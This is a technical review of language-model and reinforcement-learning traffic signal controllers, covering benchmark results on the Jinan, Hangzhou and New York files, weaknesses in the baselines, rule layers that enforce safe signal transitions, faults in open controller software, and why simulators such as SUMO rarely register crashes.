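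The reinforcement-learning controller, Advanced-CoLight, had the shortest travel times on both Hangzhou files. It uses information from neighbouring junctions, which LLMLight's model does not have. When the researchers removed that information, LLMLight's model performed better than Advanced-CoLight.

Travel time and queue length largely measure the same thing. Multiplying the average queue length by 3,600 seconds and dividing by the number of cars gives the average time each car spends queuing. On Jinan 1, this is 170.71 × 3,600 / 6,295, or about 98 seconds, for max pressure and 91 seconds for the best fine-tuned model. The difference accounts for most of the 7.5-second gap in their travel times, so better results on both measures are not much more evidence than a better result on one.

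This arithmetic also shows a problem in the ChatGPT-3.5 row. An average queue of 953 cars works out to 545 seconds of queuing per car, longer than the average trip of 537 seconds. Either one figure is wrong or the travel time leaves out many stranded cars. Still, ChatGPT-3.5 did badly on all three measures. One of its published answers contained an argument for giving a green light to the lanes with the fewest vehicles.

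General language ability was not enough for models of that generation. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters averaged about 723 seconds on Hangzhou 1, worse than the 621 seconds for random switching. Fine-tuning reduced its average to 311 seconds. The researchers collected GPT-4's decisions and reasoning in the simulator, kept the decisions that a critic network rated best, and trained the smaller model to imitate them. They then sampled several answers from the trained model and trained it to make those with higher-rated actions more likely. Because the critic was trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator, much of the fine-tuned model's skill comes from simulated trial and error.

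### Results from 2026

Later studies have rerun LLMLight alongside their own controllers, which provides a partial check on the original result. Zhao and colleagues tested ProcessLight in CityFlow with shorter greens. Zhang and colleagues tested VLALight on a platform built on SUMO. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CuraLight*, used SUMO with irregular junctions and let the controller choose the length of each green. All of them report average travel time, in seconds, for a file called Hangzhou 1:

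| Study | Green time | Fixed time | Max pressure | LLMLight | New controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMLight* | 30 s | 616.02 | 325.33 | 310.78 | – |
| Zhao and colleagues (ProcessLight) | 15 s | 564.91 | 343.97 | 336.63 | 314.99 |
| Zhang and colleagues (VLALight) | 25 s | 544.46 | 306.45 | 299.53 | 294.90 |
| Guo and colleagues (CuraLight) | variable | 473.00 | 257.82 | 328.34 | 238.74 |

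In the first three studies, LLMLight beats max pressure by 4.5%, 2.1% and 2.3%. This small advantage on regular four-phase junctions seems real, because it held after a change of simulator and two changes of green time. The replication is not fully independent, because two of LLMLight's researchers also worked on VLALight. ProcessLight beats max pressure by 8.4% and was trained only on synthetic traffic, not on the Hangzhou file.

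Some of the ProcessLight results are inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues measure waiting time over the whole trip, so with 2,983 cars in an hour, the average queue should be 0.83 (2,983/3,600) times the average waiting time. That holds for every controller in their Hangzhou 1 results except an untuned Llama model and ProcessLight, whose ratio is 0.93. The same check suggests that they swapped the Jinan 1 and Jinan 2 columns for some controllers. These may be mistakes in preparing the table, and they don't show that the travel times are wrong, but an independent rerun would be useful.

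The ranking changes in CuraLight's tests. LLMLight is 27% slower than max pressure on Hangzhou 1, and on Jinan 3 it is slower than even fixed-time control. Traffic-R1, another fine-tuned controller, also does worse than max pressure on Hangzhou 1. The networks have the same names as in earlier tests, but Jinan now has 17 junctions and Hangzhou 19, the junctions vary in shape, and the traffic volumes are different. Presumably the older models do badly because they were trained on identical four-phase junctions with fixed green times.

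In CuraLight's training, a reinforcement-learning agent discards the weakest of several candidate timings, language models generate arguments for the rest, and another model compares the arguments. The resulting scores set the weight of each example used to fine-tune a 12-billion-parameter model. On Jinan 1, the finished controller averaged 148.95 seconds, 25% less than max pressure at 199.26. GPT-5-mini, a general model with no traffic training, averaged 149.23, and the two were also nearly level on Hangzhou 1. CuraLight was much faster than GPT-5-mini on Jinan 3 (183 seconds against 264) but much slower on Jinan 2 (212 against 177).

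An off-the-shelf model can now match a specially trained one on some files, whereas ChatGPT-3.5 fell far short. The 25% lead over max pressure is harder to interpret because max pressure may have run with a fixed green time. If it did, some of the lead comes from varying the green time, which a conventional controller could also do.

On the standard files, language models have their largest lead over max pressure in the New York network. Trips on New York 1 averaged 976 seconds under VLALight, 20% less than the 1,215 seconds under max pressure, although VLALight had only limited camera views and max pressure had exact counts. But trips averaged 1,032 seconds under CoLight, a reinforcement-learning controller from 2019, so VLALight's lead over CoLight was only 5%, and on New York 2 it was 1%. VLALight and CoLight both share information between junctions, which probably matters more in a network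 of 196 junctions than in one of 12. Because trips averaged 16 to 20 minutes in a one-hour run, many cars were probably still travelling at the end, so the rule for unfinished trips could affect these results too.

*LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) labels its tabulated numbers "illustrative" and notes that actual SUMO output should replace them, so they are not evidence about any controller.

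Sabir and colleagues graded the evidence up to 3 August 2026 for language-model and multimodal systems across transport. Their validation scale runs from E0, no test of the system on its task, to E4, sustained routine use. LLMLight is at E2 because its decisions changed the course of a running simulation. No study in their group on signal control and public operations reached a higher level. They found that none of these studies compared its model with an alternative in a way that isolates the model's contribution, and concluded that the evidence does not support "LMA-specific control superiority" (LMA means large multimodal agent).

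That conclusion rests on only four families of studies. Two of them, LLMLight and work by Movahedi and Choi, had a language model choose phases in a running simulation. A third worked offline, and the fourth answers questions about public-transport data. The review does not include CuraLight, and ProcessLight and VLALight appeared after its cut-off date. It therefore shows only that the studies in its sample had not demonstrated a special advantage, not that no advantage exists. Its point about isolation still applies to the newer studies. VLALight differs from max pressure in what it observes, how it was trained and whether it uses information from neighbouring intersections, so its lead on New York 1 cannot be attributed to language reasoning alone.

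### Weaknesses in the experimental design

Kwesiga and colleagues complain that reinforcement-learning studies usually compare their controllers with fixed-time control, although actuated control is the prevailing practice. The same complaint applies to studies of language models. LLMLight, ProcessLight, VLALight and CuraLight all include fixed-time and max-pressure control but no actuated controller. The fixed-time plan can also be very poor. On Hangzhou 1 in LLMLight, it averaged 616 seconds, only 5 seconds better than random switching. A large gain over such a plan is almost no evidence of a gain over a plan that an engineer has fitted to the traffic.

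Kwesiga and colleagues made a stronger comparison, testing a reinforcement-learning controller against actuated control with optimised settings. Both had to respect minimum greens, clearance intervals and the standard US phase structure. The learned controller cut average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the movement. The test covered only one hypothetical junction with no right turns, but it shows that learned control can outperform well-tuned actuated control, at least in simulation. Language-model controllers might do so as well, but the studies needed to show it are missing.

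The benchmark's rules would handicap an actuated controller, because it could not end a fixed 30-second green early. LLMLight also allows only four combinations of movements. The US structure that Kwesiga and colleagues use allows eight, including left turns and through traffic from the same approach, which helps when one direction is much busier than the other. Every controller in the benchmark faces the same limits, so comparisons among them are fair, but all of them may perform worse than conventional equipment can at a real junction.

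Braun's five-city study suggests that no single conventional baseline is enough. Among the simple controllers, max pressure had the highest throughput in Karlsruhe, the longest-queue rule in Mannheim, and fixed time in Stuttgart, Heidelberg and Freiburg. A study with max pressure as its only strong baseline would have included the best simple controller in just one of the five cities. Braun acknowledges that nobody tuned the baselines, that each city had only three random traffic seeds, and that the learned controller made decisions every 5 seconds while the conventional rules mostly did so every 10. The longest-queue rule would be an especially useful baseline for a language model like LLMLight's, whose prompt recommends serving long queues, because if the two scored the same, the written reasoning would not be improving traffic flow.

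The standard tests leave out pedestrians, as LLMLight acknowledges, and also bicycles. The 18-metre crossing in the earlier example needs 22 seconds, including a 7-second walk signal and the clearance time after it, but ProcessLight's 15-second green and the 5 seconds of yellow and all-red after it total only 20. A junction with such a crossing could not use those timings when somebody wanted to cross. Right-turning cars also get through too easily in the tests, because they may go during any phase and never have to wait for pedestrians.

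Researchers have used the same few traffic files for years. *C²T* (2026) follows what it calls the "LLMLight protocol", with the same three cities, four phases, 30-3-2 timing and unrestricted right turns. Reusing the files makes results comparable, but researchers also learn which designs suit those particular hours of traffic and keep them. Studies also differ in how far they separate training from testing. ProcessLight trains on synthetic traffic and is tested on the city files. VLALight's reinforcement learning used Jinan 1 and Hangzhou 1, which are also among its seven test files. Except in its transfer tests, LLMLight trained and tested its models on the same dataset.

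LLMLight reports one number for each controller and file, with no measure of spread, so the doubt that Riehl and colleagues raise about random variation applies to it. Suppose a controller's average travel time varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. With n independent runs of each controller, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 5√(2/n) seconds. That is 7.1 seconds with one run each, almost as large as the fine-tuned model's lead over max pressure on Jinan 1, and 2.2 seconds with ten. Giving both controllers the same random traffic in each pair of runs would usually reduce the standard error further. The 5 seconds is an assumption, and measuring the actual value would require repeated runs. Learned controllers add another source of variation, since training the same model twice can produce two different controllers.

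In *SimTIO* (Li and Ke, 2026), a language model works offline, choosing changes to signal timings, speed limits and routes, and SUMO simulates the effect of each. Across five US road networks with three random seeds each, the chosen plans cut time lost at the ten worst bottlenecks by 9.2% on average. Li and Ke then gave a random search and a simple heuristic the same number of simulations. The language model found an acceptable improvement in 13 of the 15 cases, the heuristic in 12 and random search in 11. Time lost at the bottlenecks did not differ significantly between the language model and either alternative (p = 0.64 and p = 0.41). Without these comparisons, readers might have credited the language model with the whole 9.2% reduction, although 15 cases are too few to rule out a modest advantage.

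### The case for a shared benchmark

The benchmark is still worth using despite these weaknesses. CityFlow can replay the same 6,295 cars with different controllers as often as a researcher likes, which no city can do with a real rush hour. The work is also cheap enough for a small university group to test an idea and for a rival group to check it. Data collection and training for one version of LLMLight's fine-tuned model cost about 153 dollars.

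The benchmark is particularly useful for finding out which part of a system is responsible for its performance. Zhao and colleagues trained their model in several ways and ran each version on Hangzhou 1. The version rewarded only for its final choice and for using the required format averaged 334 seconds, while the version trained with their full method, which also rewards correct intermediate reasoning, averaged 315. The traffic was the same for both, so the training method is the likely cause of the difference, though single runs leave some doubt.

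Simulation also screens out bad controllers before anyone proposes them for real streets. In the VLALight tests, an untuned general vision-language model with 27 billion parameters averaged 720 seconds on Jinan 1, while fixed-time control averaged 459. Failing this badly under easy conditions is much stronger evidence against a controller than passing would be in its favour.

In LLMLight's test on Jinan 1, its best fine-tuned controller produced a lower average travel time than the other controllers over one simulated hour with 6,295 cars, 12 regular four-phase junctions, 30-second greens and no pedestrians. The test ranks the controllers only by delay under these conditions. The top three are little more than a second apart, and their order could easily change in another run. The 200-second gap between fixed time and max pressure is far too large to be chance, though it may partly reflect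 a poor fixed-time plan. The ranking provides no evidence about crashes, because cars in CityFlow cannot crash.

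## What it proves when rules outside the model enforce the yellow

No language model in the benchmark runs ended a green without a yellow, because the simulator ran the yellow and the all-red after every choice. Designs for real streets also put a rule layer between the model and the lamps. This layer is conventional software or hardware that enforces the safe transition rules whatever the model outputs. This is a sensible way to build a signal, but it makes test results harder to interpret, because a run without an improper change may reflect a good model, a working rule layer, or both.

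### Four ways to enforce the rules

The simplest method leaves the yellow to the environment, the simulator or controller that carries out the model's choice. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026), an RL study of priority for public transport, works this way. The learned controller requests a green phase every 4 seconds and cannot select a yellow. An ordinary program carries out the switch once the current green has lasted 20 seconds, and inserts a 3-second yellow. It discards requests made before the 20 seconds are up, so the learned controller has to repeat them.

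Masking removes forbidden options before the controller chooses. *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Sabatelli, 2022) describes an RL controller with a set of non-conflicting phases and a mask that allows only proper transitions between them. The mask in *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves only the current phase available during its minimum green, yellow and clearance intervals. Masking is exact for an RL network because the network scores every phase and software can delete the forbidden scores. A language model can still output a phase that the prompt left out, so software has to restrict the words it can generate or check the answer afterwards.

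A filter checks the choice after the model has made it. In *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2021), a separate logic unit ignores any request that would cut short the minimum green for pedestrians, so the current phase continues. The terms overlap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, uses "shield" for any module that modifies or rejects an unsafe action before execution, including a mask.

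*LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* describes a system in which a language model corrects another controller and a filter checks the model's output. An LSTM, a neural network for sequences, forecasts the traffic for the next minute, and a scoring rule proposes a phase. The language model accepts or changes the proposal. The filter requires a green of 10 to 45 seconds and a yellow of 3 seconds, and it also covers pedestrian requests and emergency vehicles. If the green has run for 25 seconds and the model's output would extend it by 30, the filter allows 20. It replaces other illegal actions with the nearest permitted action or with the original proposal, and it discards answers in the wrong format. The model's answer also contains a "safety_check" field, but this is only text the model generates, and the filter checks the action separately.

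*ReasonLight* lets the model retry an invalid answer up to a set limit, then runs the RL controller's proposal instead. That proposal has already passed the same check. The fallback needs checking because a proposal based only on expected traffic can also come too early.

The conflict monitor in the cabinet acts last. It has no record of the model's request and can only set the junction flashing.

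Suppose the main road's green began 6 seconds ago, the minimum green is 10 seconds, and the model names the side-street phase. The result depends on which of the four methods is in place:

| Method | What happens to the request | What drivers see |
|---|---|---|
| Environment inserts the yellow, with no other check | It goes through, after a yellow and an all-red | A main-road green that is 4 seconds too short |
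| Mask | The side street is not among the options | The main road stays green |
| Filter | Software rejects or replaces it | The main road stays green |
| Monitor alone | It reaches the lamps unchanged | The main road turns from green to red without a yellow, and the junction may then flash |

If a monitor is the only safeguard and the model skips the yellow, the two greens are still never powered at the same time, so a monitor that checks only for conflicting greens does not react. A monitor that also checks the yellow reacts, but only after main-road drivers have lost their green without warning. A monitor therefore limits how long a fault lasts but cannot replace the other methods.

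*Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control* (Usaid, Silaych and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining a mask that enforces the minimum green with an environment that inserts the yellow. The mask also prevents the controller from changing its target once the yellow has begun. The researchers have not yet tested this part of their system.

How the software handles a rejected request also affects traffic. Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, trained RL controllers that could switch to any phase, then imposed US signal rules on them. Some of these rule sets forbade about 43% of the transitions. By default, software dropped a forbidden request and held the current phase. Replacing the forbidden request with the controller's highest-ranked legal phase reduced the extra travel time for every training method they combined it with. A language model's single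 text answer doesn't rank the phases, but *OracleTSC* samples several answers from the model and counts how many name each phase, which could supply a ranking.

### The argument from enforcement

Papers on filters and masks rely on an argument that they seldom set out in full:

1. Signals cause collisions only by breaking the transition rules.
2. The rule layer enforces those rules whatever the model requests.
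3. So the model cannot make the signals unsafe.

The LSTM study comes close to stating it when it concludes that its filter allows flexible reasoning without compromising operational safety.

The argument is strong because it replaces an open-ended question about a language model with a limited one about a small program. Apart from pedestrians and emergency vehicles, the LSTM study's filter has to handle four current phases, four requested phases and 46 possible values for the elapsed green (0 to 45 seconds). An engineer can test all 736 combinations, whereas nobody can test every text a language model might write. The conclusion still depends on both premises being true.

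### Lawful signals can still be dangerous

Signals can cause collisions without breaking the transition rules. Even when every change is proper, a side street can be left on red indefinitely, a queue can block the junction, and a pedestrian can walk more slowly than the timing formula assumes.

The LSTM study's filter leaves the model a lot of this kind of freedom. The filter ends every green after at most 45 seconds, but the model still chooses the next phase, so it could alternate between the two through phases and never serve the left turns. It could also change phase as often as every 13 seconds (a 10-second green and a 3-second yellow) or as rarely as every 48, which is between 75 and 277 changes an hour. A model could therefore more than triple how often approaching drivers must decide whether to stop, without breaking the filter's rules.

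ReasonLight shows how much results can vary under the same rule layer. The paper tested its system in simulation at a four-way junction in Hong Kong and a T-junction in France. It trained the RL controller only on routine traffic, then added emergency vehicles that the controller could not recognise.

At the Hong Kong junction, the researchers compared three versions of the prompt, all subject to the same check on available phases. When the prompt contained only formatting instructions, emergency vehicles waited 11.3 seconds on average. Adding guidelines on priorities cut this to 4.7 seconds, and adding a prescribed order of reasoning cut it to 1.5 seconds. A count of rule violations would not distinguish the three versions, even though an ambulance's wait can affect whether someone survives.

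These results are also evidence for using a language model. Emergency vehicles waited 13.2 seconds under the RL controller alone. The full system reduced that wait by 88.7%, while the wait for ordinary vehicles rose from 11.5 to 12.7 seconds. This comparison somewhat overstates the system's advantage, because that RL controller was a weak baseline for emergency vehicles. They waited 8.8 seconds under max pressure and 5.2 under another RL controller, UniTSA. The full system's wait was still 71% shorter than UniTSA's.

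In another test, a barrier closed one approach for 50 seconds. The RL controller had data on the growing queue but not on the barrier, so it could keep giving green to vehicles that could not move. No filter on phase timing would stop this, because the green is lawful. ReasonLight identified the blockage from camera images and cut the average wait from 20.5 to 16.7 seconds. The model's choice of phase can therefore correct problems that the rule layer does not cover, but it can also create them.

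### The rule layer can enforce the wrong rules

The second premise requires the rule layer to contain the right rules, but several simulated rule layers are incomplete. The public-transport study used no all-red, although its software supports one. The LSTM study's listed constraints include a 3-second yellow but no all-red. At the example junction in the section on safe changes, switching from southbound to eastbound green needs an intergreen of 5.2 seconds. A filter that requires only the 3-second yellow would let the eastbound green start 2.2 seconds early and record no violation.

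Correct rules can also become outdated. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026), a study of shields in a different control problem, treats a shield as consistent only if its parameters equal those of the system it protects. In traffic, a mismatch could arise when a road's speed limit rises from 25 to 45 mph. The yellow should then increase from 3.6 to 5.1 seconds, according to the worked table from Baltimore. If nobody updates the filter, it will keep enforcing 3.6 seconds and logging those yellows as compliant.

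### The rule layer can contain software faults

A controller may fail to apply the right rules even when they are in its settings. Gao and Liu examined three controllers with public source code. Open Controller, from Helsinki, and SCOPE, a US government-funded system, have both run in field tests. The third, openTLC, is a traffic-control program written in Python. Seven of the 17 problems they found occur in ordinary operation or after a fault, without an attacker.

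openTLC's settings contained clearance times for each pair of movements, but the software did not apply them. A run of 20,000 time steps produced 54 intergreen violations across 19 pairs of movements. Its list of conflicts also omitted three pairs of crossing movements, and in tests of 1,200 steps, each of these pairs had green at the same time for 487 to 626 steps. Open Controller could change phase 17 times in eight seconds at startup and show conflicting greens.

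Open Controller read its clearance table with rows and columns swapped. In one test, a signal group turned green immediately after a conflicting group's green, although the table required a 1-second delay. The recorded output showed both groups green together for four samples. A tester who assumed that the table was the same in both directions would have missed the error.

This fault is not among the seven because Gao and Liu classify it by the access an attacker would need. But it appears in response to detector calls, which ordinary traffic also produces, so there may be more than seven faults that could occur without an attack.

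SCOPE has a second controller that checks the first, but it adds protection only if the comparison between the two works, and this check failed as well. At startup in one run, the two disagreed in all 83 matched samples while the first kept reporting a valid state. When the second controller stopped running, the first stayed green instead of going to a safe state. Part of the comparison code also accepted mismatched colours.

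The tests ran the controllers' software without a cabinet, so they did not include a hardware conflict monitor. A correctly configured monitor would probably have caught many of the conflicting greens. It would be less likely to catch an all-red that is a second too short, since conflicting greens need not have power at the same time. The study also cannot give a fault rate for the commercial controllers in daily use, because it covers three open projects that Gao and Liu did not choose as a representative sample. Corrected code removed the violations in most of the repeated tests. Still, the study shows that conventional software can fail to enforce the rules.

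A language-model controller may expose such faults more often than a fixed plan does. A plan that runs four phases in a fixed order uses only four changes, and years of operation will have tested all of them. A model that may pick any phase next can use 12, since any of the other three phases can follow each of the four. If the clearance time is wrong for one of the eight changes that the fixed plan never used, the model can trigger the error with a legal request. Engineers who replace a fixed plan with a model therefore need to retest the rule layer for every ordered pair of phases, even if nobody has altered its code.

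### Models that can edit the rules

The rule layer also cannot be assumed to work "whatever the model requests" if the model can change the layer's settings. Chat2SPaT, the plan-drafting tool, lets its model change the yellow and all-red times. Wang and colleagues found that the models produced some wrong records even with prompts written to prevent particular errors, and the tool's scripts would not correct a yellow that is well formatted but too short.

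The next program in the chain may not correct an unsafe setting either. Gao and Liu found that SCOPE accepted timing settings that removed the yellow, and others that cut a pedestrian interval from 10 seconds to 5. The controller then carried out the settings as given. Adding a check on incoming values restored both intervals.

Checking only that the yellow falls within the US manual's recommended range of 3 to 6 seconds would be too weak, because a 3-second yellow would pass on a 45 mph road that needs about 5. The check needs a minimum for each approach, calculated from its speed and slope, and the model must not be able to edit that minimum. A simpler protection is to deny the model write access to the yellow, all-red, minimum green and pedestrian clearance times. This reduces efficiency only slightly, because the model can still choose the phase and how long to extend the green beyond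 its minimum.

### What a run without violations measures

Let q be the share of decisions in which the model requests something illegal, and m the share of those requests that the rule layer lets through. The share of decisions that end in a violation on the street is

V = q × m.

If the rule layer blocks every illegal request, there will be no violations whether the model makes such requests never or half the time. A run with no violations therefore provides no information about how often the model makes illegal requests. It may also provide little information about the share that the rule layer misses. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of its requests are illegal, and the rule layer stops all 50. If those requests count as independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the share missed is still about 6%. If the model makes no illegal requests, the run has not tested the rule layer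 at all. Engineers learn more about a rule layer by deliberately sending it thousands of illegal requests.

The informative figures are how often the model requested something illegal and how often the rule layer stepped in. The study of shield consistency defines the second of these as the intervention rate:

IR = E[ 1( π(x) ∉ c(x) ) ],

where x is the current state, π(x) the controller's proposal and c(x) the set of actions that the shield permits. The expression in brackets is 1 when the proposal lies outside the permitted set and 0 otherwise, and E averages over the states that the system visits while the shield is running. A high rate indicates a mismatch between controller and shield. Because the shield also affects which states occur, the rate does not predict how the same model would behave without one.

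A single intervention rate can also mislead. If the public-transport controller requests a switch from the fourth second of a green onwards, the program rejects the requests at 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds and accepts the one at 20. The intervention rate is 80%, although the rejected requests were merely early. One request in a thousand for conflicting greens would be far more serious. Studies should therefore count answers with no usable phase, early switches, forbidden transitions and conflicting greens separately.

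Few published figures come close to measuring the rate of illegal requests. *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts* has the most useful ones for language models. On the Hangzhou 2 traffic file, a plain language-model agent gave incoherent, repetitive or constraint-violating output in 558 of 6,048 interactions, or 9.23%. The study's own controller, HeraldLight, did so in 9 of 5,525, or 0.163%. At 100 decisions an hour, that is about nine bad outputs an hour for the plain agent and four a day for HeraldLight. These counts combine all three kinds of output, and a repetitive answer may still name a legal phase, so the rate of illegal requests could be anywhere from zero up to these figures.

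ReasonLight reports how many of the RL controller's proposals survived the model's review, and this number falls as emergency vehicles become more common. It does not report how many answers were invalid, how many retries the system made or how often it fell back on the RL controller. A fallback and a deliberate approval lead to the same action, so a high number of surviving proposals could mean that the model agreed or that its answers were unusable.

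The LSTM study makes the right comparison in a table, with 4.8% violations without the filter and none with it, but these figures are illustrative, not measured. *SIGMA* (2026), which describes a traffic controller with a language-model component, simulates failures of the language model with a chosen probability p and switches to a simpler configuration for the whole episode whenever one occurs. Expected performance is then (1 − p) times that of the full system plus p times that of the simpler one. This usefully shows how much failures affect traffic, but p is an assumed failure rate rather than a measured one. For RL controllers, Al Rafi and colleagues count attempted illegal transitions per episode, and studies of language models could do the same.

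Some software replaces invalid answers before anyone can count them. OracleTSC's parser first looks for a valid phase between the required tags. If it finds none, it takes the last phase mentioned in the text, and if the text mentions none, it returns a default phase. An answer that ends by rejecting the north–south phase could therefore select it. The simulator receives a legal phase in every case, so its output doesn't show whether the model gave a clear answer or the parser fell back on another phase. A counter at each of the parser's three steps would record the difference and take almost no work to add.

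Silent correction can also affect training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises that the component that estimates the value of actions should learn from the executed action, not only from the unsafe proposal. Otherwise, good traffic after a correction counts in favour of the illegal request that the shield replaced. *DGLight* partly addresses this problem by giving answers with no valid phase a separate fallback reward.

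### Judging conflicts without a rule layer

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Traffic Control Systems at Urban Intersections* (2024) gives some idea of what a model does when it has to judge conflicts itself. Masri, Ashqar and Elhenawy gave language models written descriptions of two to eight vehicles approaching a junction, including each vehicle's lane, speed, distance and destination, and asked whether any of them would conflict. A conventional program determined the correct answers from crossing paths, arrival times and priority rules. Half of the test scenes contained a conflict, so guessing would score about 50%.

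| GPT-4o-mini | Mixed scenes | Four vehicles | Eight vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 61.9% | 53.6% | 50.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 83.0% | 81.0% | 71.0% |

The Gemini and Llama models scored between 48% and 61%, and most were close to guessing. On the mixed scenes, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini missed 180 of 1,000 real conflicts, so it found 82% of them, though the paper's results table lists 85%. It also raised 151 false alarms in 1,000 safe scenes. In scenes with eight vehicles, it missed 324 of 1,000 conflicts.

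The explanations also contain errors. In one published example, the fine-tuned model described a car as already entering the junction, although the input placed it 208 metres away. In another, it told a westbound car to yield because an eastbound car was closer, but at the speeds given, the westbound car would have arrived about a second earlier.

These were small models from 2024, and current ones would very likely do much better. They also judged the paths of individual vehicles at a junction without signals, which is a different task from choosing a signal phase. The 83% therefore does not estimate how often a language-model controller would request conflicting greens. It does show that a model can write fluent safety explanations while missing nearly one conflict in five, which is a reason not to use such a model as the filter. For a signal, ordinary software can do the same job with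 just a lookup in a table of conflicting movements.

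## Whether simulated scores measure safety

A rule layer controls the form of each signal change, but whether anyone gets hurt also depends on what drivers and pedestrians do next. A simulator could show that a controller is safe only if the simulated road users made the same mistakes as real people, about as often, and the simulator recorded the resulting crashes. The test would also have to include dangerous situations in realistic proportions and run long enough to count rare events.

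The amount of simulated time needed to compare crash rates is alone a serious obstacle. Suppose a junction has five crashes a year under its present controller and would have six under a new one. Over T years the expected counts differ by T, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(5T + 6T). The expected difference reaches two standard deviations after 44 years. Even with perfectly realistic crash rates, a simulator test would therefore need about 385,000 one-hour runs of each controller. A language model that chooses a phase every 35 seconds would make about 40 million decisions in those runs.

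Researchers who test automated vehicles have the same problem. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) cites an estimate that showing human-level safety might take hundreds of millions of miles. Its simulator, TeraSim, first has to reproduce how often safety-critical events occur on real roads, and then makes the rare ones more common to save time. Usually, an event made 1,000 times more common in this way counts a thousandth as much in the final estimate. This works only if the original frequencies were right. Zhang and colleagues compared CityFlow's trip times with SUMO's, but that comparison doesn't test whether cars nearly crash as often in CityFlow as on real roads.

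### Why simulated drivers rarely crash

SUMO's default driver model, which Stefan Krauß developed in the 1990s, starts from the requirement that cars do not hit each other. Erdmann and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO's Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, give the safety condition as

v²/(2b) + vτ ≤ V²/(2B) + g,

where v and V are the speeds of the following and leading cars, b and B their braking rates, τ the follower's minimum time headway, and g the gap. As in CityFlow's collision rule, which is a variant of this condition, the follower must be able to stop in the room it has if the leader brakes. When both cars brake equally hard, the highest safe speed is

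v_safe = −bτ + √((bτ)² + V² + 2bg).

If the leading vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, with a braking rate of 4.5 m/s² and a headway of 1 second, a follower 10 metres behind may also drive at 10 m/s. If the gap is only 5 metres, the follower has to slow to 8.4 m/s, whereas a real driver in a hurry might stay 5 metres behind at 10 m/s.

The guarantee holds only if the cars start in a safe state, the simulator's time step does not exceed τ, and the follower does not brake harder than the leader. The last condition is needed because the formula considers only where the two cars come to rest, and a follower that plans to brake late and hard can hit the leader before they stop. SUMO avoids this by having the follower assume that the leader brakes at least as hard as the follower does, so the follower keeps a longer distance.

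Erdmann and Wagner call this freedom from crashes a "show-stopper" for modelling traffic safety. SUMO can add random errors to a driver's perception of the gap to the vehicle ahead and of that vehicle's speed, but Erdmann and Wagner warn that a full safety model would take considerable further work. Researchers have almost no measurements for setting these errors, because they can observe a driver's reaction but not the misjudgement behind it.

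Other driver models have the same limitation. In *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), researchers had a lead car brake in front of a simulated driver in a different simulator, highway-env. A pilot with the driver model's default settings produced no contact because the model keeps such large gaps. The main experiment had 4,200 braking events. The researchers varied the drivers from timid to aggressive and recorded the smallest gap as well as any contact.

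### Yellow, red and conflicting greens

Simulated drivers also obey the lights. In SUMO, cars must stop at red, according to the manual's *Traffic Lights* page. At yellow, they slow down if they are far from the junction and otherwise drive on. CityFlow uses much the same rule. Drivers in either simulator run a red out of impatience only if the user sets this up.

In SUMO, a yellow that is too short for the traffic's speed causes emergency braking and potentially rear-end collisions, according to the manual page *Safety*. The effect depends on the vehicle settings. When a user reported such braking, Jakob (2022), a SUMO developer, explained that a 3-second yellow at 50 km/h causes it in cars with very low braking rates, around 1.2 m/s². The standard yellow formula gives a yellow of 6.8 seconds for such a car.

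Jakob listed four remedies: allowing harder emergency braking and turning off the warning, letting cars drive through the yellow, raising the normal braking rate, or lengthening the yellow. Only the last changes the signal. The other three remove the warnings by changing the drivers or the reporting, so a study may report no emergency braking because of its vehicle settings. Vehicle settings can also cause emergency braking. SUMO's network builder sizes yellows for vehicles that brake at 3 m/s² or more, and a developer warns in *Emergency braking on red* (2024) that vehicles with weaker brakes may face a "dangerously short yellow phase".

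If an experimenter gives two crossing movements a full green at the same time, cars in SUMO drive across without slowing down unless another vehicle is already in the way, and they can collide. By default, SUMO records only collisions outside the junction, and the user has to turn on a separate check for those inside it. Some road networks leave out the lanes inside junctions. SUMO's *Intersections* explains that cars then jump from the stop line to the far side and cannot collide in between.

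Zhang and colleagues do not describe what happens in CityFlow when two conflicting movements have a green light at the same time. Wherever two paths cross, the software determines which car passes and which one yields, and the driver model rules out collisions, so conflicting greens would probably cause some hesitation and delay. The simulator would not necessarily reject them, since a phase in CityFlow's *Roadnet File Format* consists of a duration and a list of permitted movements, and a faulty list could include two that cross.

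SUMO can expose many of these hazards if the user changes the defaults:

| Hazard | Default in SUMO | Change that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A driver runs a red light | Every driver stops | Let some drivers ignore a red for a set time after it appears |
| Two cars collide inside the junction | No record of the collision | Turn on the check for junction collisions |
| A queue blocks the junction | Cars stay behind the stop line if they would probably get stuck | Turn off the rule that keeps junctions clear |
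| A driver misjudges the car ahead | The driver has the exact gap and speed | Add random perception errors |

In the earlier example, eastbound cars enter on a lawful green and stop in the path of the side street. With the default for blocked junctions, most simulated drivers would never enter, so a controller that keeps sending cars towards a full exit would appear only to cause delay.

SUMO's collision counts can include cars that never touched. By default, it registers a collision whenever the gap between two cars falls below their preferred minimum, normally 2.5 metres. Its check inside junctions can also produce false alarms. Jakob (2017) warned that this check is very sensitive to lane shape, and Jakob (2021), in *Safety*, traced some errors to mistakes in the map. After a collision, SUMO normally moves the following car to the next road on its route, so no wreck blocks the traffic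 behind.

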